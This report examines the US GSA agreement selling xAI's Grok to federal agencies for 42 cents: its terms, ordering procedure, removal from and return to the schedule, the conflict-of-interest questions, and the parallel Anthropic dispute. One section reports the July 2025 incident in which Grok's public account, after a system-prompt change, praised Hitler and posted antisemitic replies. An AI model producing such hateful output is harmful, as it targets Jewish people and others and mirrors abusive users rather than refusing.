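# The GSA agreement to supply xAI's Grok to US federal agencies

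## Background: how the US government buys AI, and who xAI is

On 25 September 2025, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for the whole federal government, announced an agreement with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Under the agreement, any federal agency can buy access to xAI's Grok models for 42 cents per organisation, which covers everyone who works there. The offer runs until March 2027.

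### GSA, the schedule and the resellers

GSA is the federal government's landlord and its central purchasing office. It says it manages over 360 million square feet of rentable property and oversees more than $110 billion in products and services under federal contracts. One of its divisions, the Federal Acquisition Service, handles the purchasing. Josh Gruenbaum was the division's commissioner in 2025. For most software, the division agrees on prices and terms with sellers, and each agency then decides whether to order.

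Those terms are in the Multiple Award Schedule, usually called "the schedule", a standing catalogue of contracts that GSA has negotiated in advance. An agency that orders from the schedule avoids running its own procurement from scratch. GSA's *OneGov IT*, a web page for government buyers, reminds agencies that they must still follow the ordering procedures of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's purchasing rulebook. Officials must obtain quotes, document that sellers had a fair opportunity, and respect their own agency's spending thresholds and approvals. A place on the schedule lets a company sell at a known price, but it does not commit any agency to buying or using the product.

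Many software makers sell through the schedule by way of a reseller, a firm that holds a schedule contract and sells other companies' products under it. GSA says resellers also provide engineering support, logistics, staff with security clearances, and financing. Grok's reseller is Carahsoft, which advertises the offer to agencies in *Procure xAI Grok Enterprise through GSA OneGov*.

### Why GSA started OneGov

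By 2025 GSA saw its dependence on resellers as a weakness. In *Launching the OneGov Strategy, for IT* (2025), it wrote that buying through intermediaries limited the government's view of its own purchases, complicated invoicing and left gaps in accountability. Agencies that negotiated separately also paid different prices for identical products. GSA launched OneGov on 29 April 2025 to address these problems. It would negotiate directly with the companies that make the products, as if the government were a single buyer, and offer the resulting price to every agency. The government's size gives it considerable leverage, as GSA puts annual federal spending on information technology at more than $100 billion.

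Two earlier deals served as models for the programme, a governmentwide agreement with Microsoft and a Google deal that temporarily cut the price of its Workspace office software by 71 per cent. GSA also linked the programme to an executive order that President Trump signed that April. *GSA Announces “OneGov Strategy” to Further Administration’s Focus on Commercial Acquisitions* (2025), by the law firm Wiley, identifies it as Executive Order 14271, which favours commercial products over ones made to government specification.

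GSA announced the programme in a press release and a blog post. A month later it had no strategy document, though officials were writing one, according to Federal News Network's *What's missing from GSA's OneGov strategy* (2025). GSA has also been slower to buy directly from makers than the launch suggested. It says it deliberately ran many of the early offers through resellers as a transition, and will move more of them to direct contracts over time.

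That transition was still under way nineteen months after the launch. *Buy SI*, a GSA purchasing page last updated on 25 November 2026, lists AI assistants from five companies. GSA instructs agencies to contact a reseller for products from four of them (Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI). Only Perplexity, which makes an AI search tool, has a product that agencies can order on GSA Advantage, GSA's shopping site. So although GSA negotiated the price of Grok with xAI, agencies order it from a reseller.

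### Security checks and the testing platform

Besides a product's price on the schedule, an agency needs to know whether it can safely put its data into the product. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) checks the security of cloud services before agencies rely on them. GSA tells buyers that every cloud provider must either have a FedRAMP authorisation or be in the process of getting one.

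An authority to operate is an agency's own formal decision to accept the security risk of running a particular system. Bracken (2026) reported in *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* that the decision can take months. GSA advises agencies to build on an authority that another agency has already granted.

USAi is a GSA platform where federal staff can try and compare AI models from several companies. GSA launched it in August 2025 at no charge. It later replaced free access with a platform fee plus the cost of usage, as Will (2026) reported on 2 September 2026 in *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says*.

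### The AI Action Plan and the rush of offers

GSA built OneGov to buy ordinary office software more cheaply. A change in White House policy turned it towards AI. President Biden's administration had asked agencies to adopt AI with safeguards for safety, privacy and civil rights. Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day back in office, and on 23 July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, a list of 103 recommended policy actions. *The White House Sets Forth Vision For AI Procurement And Deployment* (Lee, Huffman and colleagues, 2025), a briefing for government contractors, describes faster federal purchasing and use of AI as one of the plan's main themes.

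Under the plan, GSA was to create an "AI procurement toolbox", a set of standard models that any agency could choose from, each complying with the laws on privacy, data governance and transparency. A council of the agencies' chief AI officers was to coordinate adoption across the government. The plan also stated that agencies should contract only with developers of leading language models who ensure that their systems are objective and free from ideological bias. It built on two memoranda about the use and purchase of AI issued in April by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for agencies.

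GSA opened USAi on 14 August 2025, three weeks after the plan appeared, and Lee and colleagues treat it as a first answer to the request for a toolbox. In August and September, GSA also reached OneGov agreements with OpenAI for ChatGPT, Anthropic for Claude, Google for Gemini and Meta for Llama. The Meta agreement was different because Llama is a family of open-source models, and GSA presented its benefit as sparing agencies individual negotiations. Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the document-storage company Box also joined OneGov in those two months with packages that included AI tools.

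xAI came last among the large model developers. GSA's announcement described Grok as the final "frontier" model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, to join its range. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s Grok AI Cleared for Use Across US Government Agencies* likewise placed the deal in a series that followed the Action Plan's call for more government use of AI. The timing matters for judging how unusual the agreement was. GSA was signing up nearly every big American developer that summer, so a OneGov offer did not by itself mark xAI out for special favour.

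### xAI, Grok and Elon Musk

xAI was a young company when it began selling to the government. Musk founded it in 2023, and its best-known product is Grok, a name that covers both a chatbot and the language models behind it. In July 2025 xAI started a line of business for public bodies, Grok for Government, and announced a contract with the Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic received contracts with the same ceiling. According to Mathews (2025), in *Elon Musk spent months slashing federal contracts*, xAI also offered to build custom models for national security customers, to run them in classified settings, and to supply engineers with government clearance.

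xAI's chief executive, Elon Musk, had only recently left the government. He served the Trump administration in 2025 as a special government employee, a temporary status for outside advisers, and Datamation's *Musk’s Grok AI lands US government deal* puts his tenure at 130 days. He worked on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting effort, and MeriTalk credits him with leading many of its first initiatives. By July 2025 DOGE claimed to have saved taxpayers $190 billion, largely by cancelling federal contracts. Mathews notes that DOGE had reportedly given no documentation for 40 per cent of the cuts and that outside analyses found the totals greatly exaggerated.

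Musk's public quarrel with Trump that summer complicates the suspicion that his closeness to the president won xAI its place on the list. In June, after Musk attacked Trump's tax and spending bill, Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of all Musk's companies, which had won more than $38 billion in federal contracts over the years. Musk responded by suggesting that he would retire the Dragon capsule, which NASA depends on to carry astronauts to the International Space Station.

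Musk kept some ties to the administration after the quarrel. Katie Miller, a former ally of his in the administration, is married to Trump's deputy chief of staff, Stephen Miller. She had joined xAI by July, when she was promoting its government plans on social media. By late September, relations had recovered enough for Musk to thank the president in GSA's announcement. Musk held no government post when the agreement was signed.

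### From start-up to part of SpaceX

SpaceX, Musk's rocket and satellite company, has since acquired xAI. The acquisition took effect on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. xAI had already acquired another of Musk's businesses, the social network X (formerly Twitter), in March 2025 in an all-stock deal that Fortune (2026) valued at $33 billion.

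In the merger, investors received 0.1433 of a SpaceX share for each xAI share, though some xAI executives could take $75.46 in cash instead. The terms valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion, according to an unnamed source in GDN Online's *SpaceX acquires xAI in record setting deal*. The Nightly's *SpaceX acquires xAI as Elon Musk looks to unify ambitions* reported that xAI became a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX under the merger agreement.

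Musk's control of xAI changed little with the mergers. He already controlled SpaceX, xAI and X, so SpaceX's accounts treat the other two as though they had belonged to the group throughout the periods shown. SpaceX also told investors in June 2026 that he would hold about 82.4 per cent of the votes after the share sale. The main change for agencies is that the supplier of Grok, which they can buy for 42 cents, now belongs to a company the government already relies on for spaceflight.

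In July 2026, xAI became SpaceXAI (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said the unit would be renamed SpaceXSI because Trump had called for the term "super intelligence" to replace "artificial intelligence". He had not set a date for the change (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). GSA has adopted Trump's term, so its purchasing page is now titled "Buy SI" and refers to "SI tools". The page still lists xAI as Grok's seller.

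## What the agreement gives an agency

An agency that orders under the agreement gets a Grok subscription for all its employees, help from xAI engineers and some training. GSA has published the terms only in summary. It keeps a detailed sheet on each OneGov agreement behind a login for government users, so everyone else has to rely on its press release, its listings for buyers and the sales material of Carahsoft, the reseller. These documents make the price clear, but not which models are included or the end date.

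### What 42 cents covers

In its OneGov listing, GSA prices Grok at $0.42 per "participating department, agency, or bureau" and says this gives every federal employee in the organisation access. This is a single charge for the full 18 months, since xAI (2025) put the cost at 42 cents "for the period".

If 24 large agencies each placed an order, they would pay $10.08 in total. A department with 100,000 employees would pay $0.0000042 per employee, or less than a thousandth of a cent.

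Carahsoft's *Grok Enterprise Offer to US Federal Government Purchase*, a one-page guide for buyers, gives the list price of an annual licence as $360. At that price, licences for those 100,000 employees would cost the department $54 million over 18 months. Even an agency with a single user would save more than 99.9 per cent of the $540 it would pay at list price over the same period, which is more than the 99 per cent discount Carahsoft advertises.

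The unit of sale is loosely defined, because a bureau is usually part of a department. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), for example, is a bureau of the Treasury. GSA's wording suggests that one payment by the Treasury would cover IRS staff too, and that the IRS could also order on its own. The difference in cost is trivial, but it matters that a bureau can apparently accept the offer without waiting for its parent department.

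State and local governments cannot use the offer. GSA limits Grok to federal buyers on its purchasing page, but opens the Anthropic and OpenAI deals to state, local, territorial and tribal governments as well. GSA allows an agency to authorise a contractor, in writing, to order from OneGov agreements when the work on a government contract calls for it. But its Grok entry mentions only federal employees, so it is unclear whether contractors who work in an agency's offices may share its subscription.

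Carahsoft promises "unlimited seats", which means that any number of employees can have an account, not that their use is unlimited. According to GSA's press release, agencies that move to a paid subscription get "higher rate limits", which are caps on how many requests a user can make in a given time. The 42-cent version must therefore have lower limits, which GSA has not published. An agency that wanted all its staff to rely on Grok every day would need to ask what those limits are.

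### The product and its names

The 42-cent offer covers only part of Grok for Government. GovConWire's *Elon Musk's xAI Launches Grok For Government* describes Grok for Government as a set of products that includes search tools and custom models. GSA calls the discounted product "Grok for Government Teams" on its purchasing page, and Carahsoft calls it "Grok Enterprise for Government Teams" in its guide. The matching terms indicate that both names refer to the same offer.

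According to the reseller Carahsoft, the subscription can search current information, work with text, code and images, and apply "multi-agent reasoning", in which several instances of a model work on one task. Administrators can give different employees different levels of access. Carahsoft also cites a SOC 2 Type 2 report, a commercial audit of how well a company's security controls worked over a period of months. Such an audit does not replace the government's own security checks. *The Highest-Impact AI Solutions for Federal Customers*, Carahsoft's broader page on xAI's products, adds that Grok draws on live data from the social network X and that xAI's policy is not to train its models on customers' data.

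Carahsoft is less clear about whether the 42-cent package covers software that agencies build themselves. Such software would reach Grok through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The buyers' guide includes "secure API integrations" in the package, but Carahsoft also describes a separate product, the Grok Enterprise API, for agencies that want to build Grok into their own systems for tasks such as case management. xAI normally bills API use by the token, a unit of text. An agency that planned to process large numbers of documents automatically could not assume that 42 cents would cover it.

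### Which Grok models an agency can use

GSA has given two different lists of models. In its September 2025 release, it named Grok 4, then xAI's flagship, and Grok 4 Fast, a cheaper model. In its OneGov listing, it names Grok 4 and Grok 4 Mini. "Mini" may be a mistake for "Fast". xAI's *Grok Model Retirement on May 15, 2026* includes Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast among the models being withdrawn, but not Grok 4 Mini.

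Since 15 May 2026, xAI has redirected API requests for Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast to a newer model, Grok 4.3. xAI does not mention the GSA subscription in its notice to software developers about the change, and GSA's OneGov listing still used the old names in August. On 21 September 2026 xAI, by then renamed SpaceXAI, released Grok 4.7. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes it as having a larger base model and longer training than Grok 4.6.

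Some of xAI's statements suggest that federal subscribers should receive newer models. When it announced the agreement, xAI promised its "latest reasoning models, like Grok 4 and Grok 4 fast", which seems to name the two as examples. It also said it had committed to keeping the models in "regulated government environments" level with its commercial ones. But xAI made that pledge in a company announcement, and it may have been referring to the more secure paid subscriptions. In its release, GSA promises the two named models and does not mention successors.

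xAI has probably moved its 42-cent subscribers to newer models, because otherwise it would have to keep old ones running largely for their benefit. An agency could not insist on Grok 4.7 from the published terms, however. If it needed a particular model, it would have to get that into its order.

Agencies can also use a newer model, Grok 4.6, outside the GSA offer. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, added it in August 2026 to GovCloud, the part of its cloud that it reserves for government customers and others with strict security needs (AWS 2026). The 42-cent price does not apply there, because Carahsoft requires agencies to buy the promotional subscription through its own GSA contract.

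### What happens on 14 March 2027

GSA lists 14 March 2027 as the offer's expiration date. It does not say whether this is only the deadline for agencies to order or whether their access to Grok will also end then.

Press reports from the week of the announcement differ on what ends in March 2027. MeriTalk wrote that agencies had until then "to get on board", and Bloomberg Government also treated the date as the deadline for purchases. FedScoop's *xAI strikes GSA deal for Grok after weeks of speculation* reported that the offer lasts 18 months "should an agency purchase the models", which could mean that each buyer gets a full 18 months. Nextgov's *GSA inks OneGov deal with Grok AI* described Grok as available for federal operations until March 2027, and Tom's Hardware described the deal itself as "terminating" that month.

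The difference between these readings matters a lot to an agency that orders late. An agency that ordered on 1 December 2026 would get about three and a half months of Grok for its 42 cents if access ends for everyone on 14 March 2027. If each order runs for 18 months, it could use Grok until the end of May 2028.

Carahsoft's guide gives the best evidence of when access ends, though it contradicts itself. It sets a "period of performance" from 17 September 2025 to 14 March 2027. In government contracting, that phrase means the time during which a supplier must deliver, so access appears to end in March 2027. But the guide also promises a subscription of at least 18 months. Even an agency that ordered on the day GSA announced the offer, eight days after the period began, would have slightly less than 18 months before the March end date.

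The guide's small print appears to limit the discount to contracts that agencies sign or modify "on or before September 17th, 2025", the day the offer began. Carahsoft presumably meant "on or after", since GSA was still listing the offer in November 2026.

Access probably ends for every subscriber on 14 March 2027. The fixed dates are more specific than the promise of 18 months, and they fit xAI's description of 42 cents as the cost "for the period". An agency can remove the doubt by having Carahsoft write the end date into its quote.

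An agency could keep buying Grok from the reseller Carahsoft after the promotion ends in March, but the offer does not guarantee the price after that. According to Carahsoft's *xAI Government Procurement Contracts*, its GSA schedule contract runs until 21 August 2028 and can be extended.

### Engineers, training and the paid upgrade

xAI's engineers may be the most valuable part of the package. In its OneGov listing, GSA promises support from a "forward-deployed" team, a term for engineers who work alongside a customer and do not simply answer calls from a help desk. Carahsoft's guide gives their tasks as deploying Grok, configuring the model and connecting it securely to an agency's data. xAI calls them "Grok Engineers" and presented the team as something no rival was offering.

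Agencies cannot be sure how much help they will get. Carahsoft promises dedicated support to "each participating agency", while xAI described one dedicated team for the government's departments and agencies. The published terms do not specify a number of engineers, hours of work or response times. A few agencies with large projects could keep a shared team busy, and a small bureau that had paid the same 42 cents would have no published standard for claiming some of the team's time.

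The training terms are similarly brief. According to GSA's release, xAI will provide introductory programmes and "custom enablement over time", which presumably means help adapted to an agency's own work. GSA has also promoted the offer to agencies itself, with a one-hour online briefing on xAI's products on 28 April 2026, seven months into the agreement. Half of the session was for questions. GSA's event notice, *OneGov Limited Time Offers*, describes it as strictly informational.

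Agencies that need more features or higher rate limits can move to a paid subscription through what GSA calls an "upgrade path". GSA describes the upgraded versions of Grok as "aligned" with FedRAMP and with the Defense Department's Impact Levels, which grade cloud systems by the sensitivity of the data they may hold. An agency with sensitive data may therefore need to upgrade from the 42-cent subscription.

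GSA has not published a price for the upgrade, and Tom's Hardware reported the amounts as unknown when the agreement began. The $360 list price is a poor guide because Carahsoft gives it for the product in the promotion, which Carahsoft calls "Grok Enterprise". GSA uses "Grok enterprise subscriptions" for the paid tier above that product. The similar names make it hard to tell what an agency would gain by upgrading, or whether it would pay more than $360 a user.

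### How an agency places an order

GSA negotiated a price for Grok but did not buy it for any agency. Musk's statement that the agreement "unlocked" xAI's models "for every federal agency" is accurate only in the sense that agencies can buy Grok at that price. Carahsoft requires no minimum purchase, and GSA's listings do not show which agencies have ordered. An agency must complete several steps of its own before it can use Grok.

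An agency first decides whether it needs Grok. GSA advises buyers to define the problem before they look at products, and then to test a tool with a small group. It also points out that an agency's existing software may already include AI tools. It advises buyers to involve the officials in charge of information technology, data, security, privacy and AI. GSA's page now calls the AI official the "Chief SI Officer", following the change to "super intelligence" that Trump ordered on 29 September 2026, as Dickey reported in *AI by any other name*.

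The agency must then follow the rules for ordering from the schedule. GSA's guidance for OneGov buyers refers them to subpart 8.4 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation. That subpart used to contain the ordering procedures, though it let GSA set special ones for a particular schedule. The government has since rewritten it as part of a wider effort to shorten the regulation, and it now refers buyers to procedures in subpart 538.71 of GSA's own acquisition rules. The change took effect on 3 November 2025, about five weeks after the Grok announcement.

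Under the new procedures, an agency must seek at least three quotes for an order above the "micro-purchase threshold", according to National Law Review. That threshold is in the thousands of dollars, far above a 42-cent order. But GSA's OneGov guidance does not mention an exception for tiny orders, so a cautious contracting officer might seek quotes anyway.

With a paid subscription, an agency would have to seek quotes much sooner. Even at the $360 list price, 100 users would cost $36,000 a year. An agency could therefore adopt Grok with almost no competition between suppliers, and have to compare it with rival products only when it wanted to upgrade.

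To place the order, the agency asks Carahsoft for a quote and buys through the reseller's GSA schedule contract. Carahsoft expects each agency or department to put all its seats into a single order. It also sells xAI's products through other federal contracts, including one that NASA runs for the whole government, but offers the promotional price only through the GSA contract. GSA lets officials use government purchase cards for small OneGov orders, but notes that agencies do not usually buy software for a whole organisation that way.

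Even after an agency has paid, its security officials must decide whether to grant Grok an authority to operate before staff can enter government data. The work required depends partly on Grok's FedRAMP status and on whether another agency has already approved it. If access ends for everyone in March 2027, a three-month review would use up most of a subscription that began in December 2026.

Once the security officials agree, the agency can create accounts, decide who may use which functions and ask xAI's engineers to connect its data. GSA advises agencies to settle what information employees may enter, where the supplier stores it and how the supplier protects it. It also recommends setting usage limits and checking consumption reports, because the cost of AI services can grow quickly. That advice matters little while an agency pays a flat 42 cents, but if it keeps these records, it will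 know how much its staff use Grok when it decides whether to pay for more.

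## How Grok was listed, removed and restored, and who decided

An agency can order Grok on these terms only while GSA keeps it on the schedule. Grok first appeared there in early summer 2025, was gone by mid-August and returned at the end of August after an instruction from the White House. Contract files, web pages and an internal email support most of this chronology. Explanations for the changes come largely from unnamed people interviewed by Wired magazine.

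### The June meeting and the contract

GSA employees met xAI representatives on 4 June 2025, and Musk did not attend, according to a single unnamed source in FedScoop's *Grok for Government appears stalled for now*. Wired also described a first meeting in early June. According to The Independent's summary of the Wired story, *Trump officials wanted to give Musk's xAI a huge contract*, that meeting lasted two hours and GSA then pursued xAI enthusiastically.

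The paperwork followed within weeks. FedScoop found an xAI service agreement on Carahsoft's website, with a file marked "GSA Approved 6.26.25". The agreement refers to the Multiple Award Schedule. Its indemnification clause contains only the word "reserved", a change that sellers sometimes make for government customers. In a commercial contract, the clause would commit one side to cover the other's legal losses. "Approved" therefore seems to refer to the terms of sale. GSA's safety team was still evaluating Grok in August.

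Musk broke publicly with Trump around the time of the June meeting. If the date on the file is right, GSA accepted xAI's terms about three weeks into their quarrel.

In July, FedScoop reported that GSA's programmers also appeared to be looking at adding Grok to the agency's AI tools, based on a public page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The page disappeared from public view after FedScoop asked about it. Four days after the story, xAI announced Grok for Government and said that "every federal government department, agency, or office" could now buy its products through GSA.

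### The posts of July 2025

By then Grok had caused a scandal. Late on 7 July, xAI updated the software behind Grok's public account on X, and the next day the account praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic replies, some to users who had not asked for antisemitic content. In the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), dated 21 July, senators told Musk that Grok had repeated a trope common among neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

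xAI paused the account's replies on the evening of 8 July and apologised at the end of the week. It blamed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a company gives a model before any user writes to it. The update had brought back instructions that xAI had already retired, the company explained in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Its staff experimented with the prompt to find the lines responsible. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others told it to reflect the tone of the post it was answering and to keep the reply engaging. The result, according to xAI, was that Grok reinforced whatever hate speech it met in a conversation when it should have refused to join in.

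FedScoop pointed to a different instruction, to "not shy away" from certain claims, which xAI later removed. Musk's first explanation was that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". All three accounts are compatible, since a model that follows user prompts too readily will behave worse when its instructions tell it to copy users' tone.

The faulty instructions applied to a public account on a social network, and an agency's subscription would not necessarily include them. But the incident was relevant to federal buyers because a few lines of text had changed Grok's behaviour overnight, and the update stayed live for 16 hours.

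### Off the schedule and back on

In August, GSA announced agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not with xAI, and opened USAi without Grok. FedScoop also noticed that the reseller Carahsoft was offering xAI's products only to state and local governments by mid-August, although an archived version of its page had offered them to federal buyers through GSA.

GSA did not publicly link any of this to the July posts. A spokesperson told FedScoop that a model's absence "should not be interpreted as exclusion or a final determination" and that GSA was "engaging all companies equally". Zach Whitman, the agency's chief AI officer, said the safety board would consider Grok once his team had evaluated Grok 3 and Grok 4 together.

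In late August, Josh Gruenbaum, the head of GSA's purchasing division, emailed his staff that "Grok/xAI needs to go back on the schedule ASAP per the WH," according to Engadget's *The White House reportedly ordered xAI's Grok to be approved*, which drew on documents that Wired had obtained. He asked for "all of their products we had previously (3 & 4)" and wanted someone to contact Carahsoft immediately. Wired reported that Carahsoft's contract changed the following week to include xAI. By that Friday, Grok 3 and Grok 4 were on GSA Advantage.

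Gruenbaum's email confirms that Grok had been on the schedule and was removed, which had previously been inferred from changes to web pages. He told his staff that the order to relist it came from the White House, but he did not name the official who gave it or explain the hurry. The email is good evidence that the White House had Grok relisted. It does not show who wanted the 42-cent agreement that GSA announced about four weeks later, because it discusses only the schedule and not a discount.

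Musk and Trump's public reconciliation came too late to have caused Grok's relisting, which weakens the popular explanation that Grok came back because the two had made up. They shook hands at a memorial service for the activist Charlie Kirk on 21 September, four days before the announcement. Roytburg (2025), in *Elon Musk just sold Grok to U.S. government for 42 cents*, described it as their first conversation since the split and read the deal as a possible sign of a thaw. But Gruenbaum had sent his email weeks earlier, and Carahsoft's guide dates the offer from 17 September. Relations may still have improved in private before the handshake.

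### What unnamed people told Wired

Wired's sources described attitudes inside GSA, which the documents leave out. One employee recalled that staff had questioned the plan to adopt Grok ("Are you sure?") and that the leadership had insisted on it. The week after the July posts, managers were still asking about progress, and by this employee's account staff replied, "Do you not read a newspaper?" Two people told Wired they believed xAI lost its agreement because of the posts.

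Their belief that the July posts led to Grok's removal is plausible and fits the timing best, but neither is reported to have seen a decision to remove it for that reason. There are at least two other possible explanations. Engadget noted that GSA's approval of Grok seemed to stall after Musk and Trump quarreled, but the service agreement is dated 26 June, after the quarrel, which suggests that the quarrel alone was not enough to cause the removal. GSA itself said publicly that it had not finished evaluating Grok. That would explain why Grok was missing from USAi, but not why it disappeared from a schedule it had already joined.

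If the employee's account is accurate, GSA's leaders had wanted Grok since June, which also changes the likely meaning of the August email. The White House may have overruled doubts lower down in the agency, or removed whatever had made the leaders hesitate, rather than forcing an unwanted product on them.

### Did Musk have a conflict of interest?

Critics of the listing complained of a conflict of interest and of political direction, either of which can occur without the other. A conflict of interest exists when someone who takes part in an official decision has a private stake in the result. Political direction means that elected leaders or their aides tell purchasing officials which company to buy from or avoid.

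Musk clearly had a private stake because he controlled xAI, but it is much less clear that he took part in the decision. He left the government at about the time of the June meeting, which he reportedly did not attend, and he held no post when GSA relisted Grok. To establish a conflict of interest, an investigator would need evidence from the months before he left, for example that Musk or someone working for him arranged the meeting while he was still a special government employee.

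On 25 July 2025, two Democrats on the House Oversight Committee, Robert Garcia and Stephen Lynch, asked for evidence of that kind in the main congressional letter about GSA's own dealings with xAI. According to FedScoop's *House Oversight Democrats demand answers on Grok's use in government*, they objected to fast-tracking a technology that "stands to financially benefit Mr. Musk". They requested GSA's communications with xAI and the Defense Department, the full history of the deleted GitHub page, and a list of everyone at GSA who was evaluating xAI's models, with those people's financial disclosures. The disclosures could reveal conflicts of interest that did not depend on Musk's actions, such as an evaluator owning xAI shares. As members of the minority party, Garcia and Lynch could not subpoena the records on their own.

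Most of the other letters were about xAI's separate Pentagon contract. A group of Jewish House Democrats wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in July with concerns about Musk's potential influence on the programme, according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). Senator Elizabeth Warren sent a letter on 10 September asking whether officials had discussed the contract with Musk while he worked for the government, and whether DOGE had reviewed it, according to her office's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk's "Grok* (2025). She cited a former Pentagon contracting official who said the xAI contract "came out of nowhere" after the department had been considering other companies for months.

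Warren also raised the concern that Musk's access to sensitive contracting data while in government could help xAI outbid its rivals by revealing their terms. This concern is stronger for the Pentagon contract than for the GSA agreement. By September 2025, it was public that OpenAI and Anthropic were charging $1 and Google 47 cents, so xAI needed no inside knowledge to set its price at 42 cents.

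Musk still had a financial interest in the agreement despite its low price. xAI stood to earn almost nothing from it directly, but the company gained a way into federal offices and what Roytburg called "a coveted stamp of approval" while it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic among private customers.

### Did the White House direct the listing?

The evidence of political direction is much stronger, because Gruenbaum put the instruction in writing. An unnamed White House official wanted xAI's products on the schedule, and GSA arranged it in about a week. The official's identity matters because the instruction would also have been a conflict of interest if the official had a stake in xAI.

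It is harder to say whether the instruction contradicts GSA's claim to treat all companies equally, which the spokesperson made before Gruenbaum sent his email. In one respect the instruction made treatment more equal, since it gave xAI the same standing as its competitors. It took nothing from them, because the schedule has no fixed number of places. Gruenbaum told the Wall Street Journal in September that he wanted "strong competition and market tension" between the models, and an extra supplier serves that aim.

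The procedure looks less equal. GSA had promised "the same due diligence" for every provider, and Whitman had described a process that led from evaluation to the safety board. Gruenbaum's email, as published, mentioned neither. A GSA official later said that the agency had tested Grok and found Grok 4 acceptable, but published accounts do not establish whether it finished testing before or after the order to relist Grok. No White House instruction to list OpenAI, Google or Anthropic has become public.

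### Anthropic's removal and return

Six months later the White House used the same power against another supplier, Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic that it must allow the military to use its Claude models "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but would not permit mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Hegseth answered that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and that no supplier would ever hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February 2026 to agree.

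Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA announced the same day that it was removing the company from USAi and the schedule. Its administrator, Edward Forst, said GSA stood with the president in "rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security". Hegseth also ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label for companies that might sabotage military systems. No American company had received that label before.

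Other agencies complied quickly. The Treasury and the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced they were ending all use of Claude, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told Anthropic it was shutting the model down, according to the court opinion reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. Before a long-term ban, a contractor can normally expect notice of the charges and a formal process for contesting them, according to the same opinion, but Anthropic had neither.

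Anthropic sued on 9 March. On 26 March, Judge Rita Lin ordered GSA and 16 other agencies to stop carrying out the president's directive while the case continued. She delayed the order for a week so that the government could appeal. On 3 April, GSA withdrew its announcement and returned Anthropic to its earlier position. It cited the injunction and did not say that it had reconsidered the merits (GSA, 2026).

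The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order* (2026) leaves the department free to move to other suppliers by lawful means and does not oblige the military to buy from Anthropic. In it, Lin objected to the breadth of the measures. She reasoned that if the government was worried about control of military operations, the military could simply have stopped using Claude. A permanent ban across the government would have prevented even the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

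She made the ruling final on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By then the government had produced its records, and its whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that it wrote after two of the three measures. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and the Fifth by denying it a hearing. But she rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had exceeded his powers, so although this directive was unlawful, the ruling leaves room for a president to direct agencies' purchasing in other circumstances.

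The Pentagon fared better in a second case. On 25 September 2026 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld its designation of Anthropic under a different statute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). One judge dissented, and in October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The two courts disagree about whether the Pentagon broke the law in its own dealings with the company. The appeals court did not review the government-wide ban, which had led to Anthropic's removal from the schedule.

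On 27 October 2026, GSA signed a new OneGov agreement with Anthropic that replaced the old nominal price with a discount. Wilkinson (2026) noted in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* that the company's legal battle with the Pentagon was continuing but that its relations with officials elsewhere in the government appeared solid. Anthropic said in *Expanding our partnership with GSA to bring Claude to all levels* (2026) that weekly users of its government product had grown about eightfold since February, the month of the ban. The figure is the company's own, but it suggests that the removal did little lasting damage to demand.

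### Who controls the list

GSA runs the schedule, but in both cases it changed the list because the White House told it to. GSA (2025) presented the xAI agreement as support for the White House's AI Action Plan, and five months later it cited its responsibility under the same plan when it expelled Anthropic. Officials can use the plan to justify either decision, so it does not constrain them.

Anthropic had lost business and could ask a judge to order it restored. Grok's return did no obvious harm to anyone, because its rivals kept their own places, so there was no natural plaintiff to make the government explain itself. Courts can therefore limit a president who removes a company for its opinions more easily than one who adds a company as a favour. In the second case, the remaining check is the judgement of individual agencies, which do not have to order anything.

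The White House arguably did nothing wrong in Grok's case. Voters elect a president to run the executive branch, and GSA's leaders answer to him. The government's choice of AI systems is a matter of policy as well as price, and career staff have no mandate to keep a product out because they dislike it or its owner. Lin herself accepted part of this reasoning when she wrote in March that the government may choose contracting partners whose views on AI in warfare fit its own. By the same logic, a president who wanted agencies to have every leading American model could reasonably tell GSA to add the missing one.

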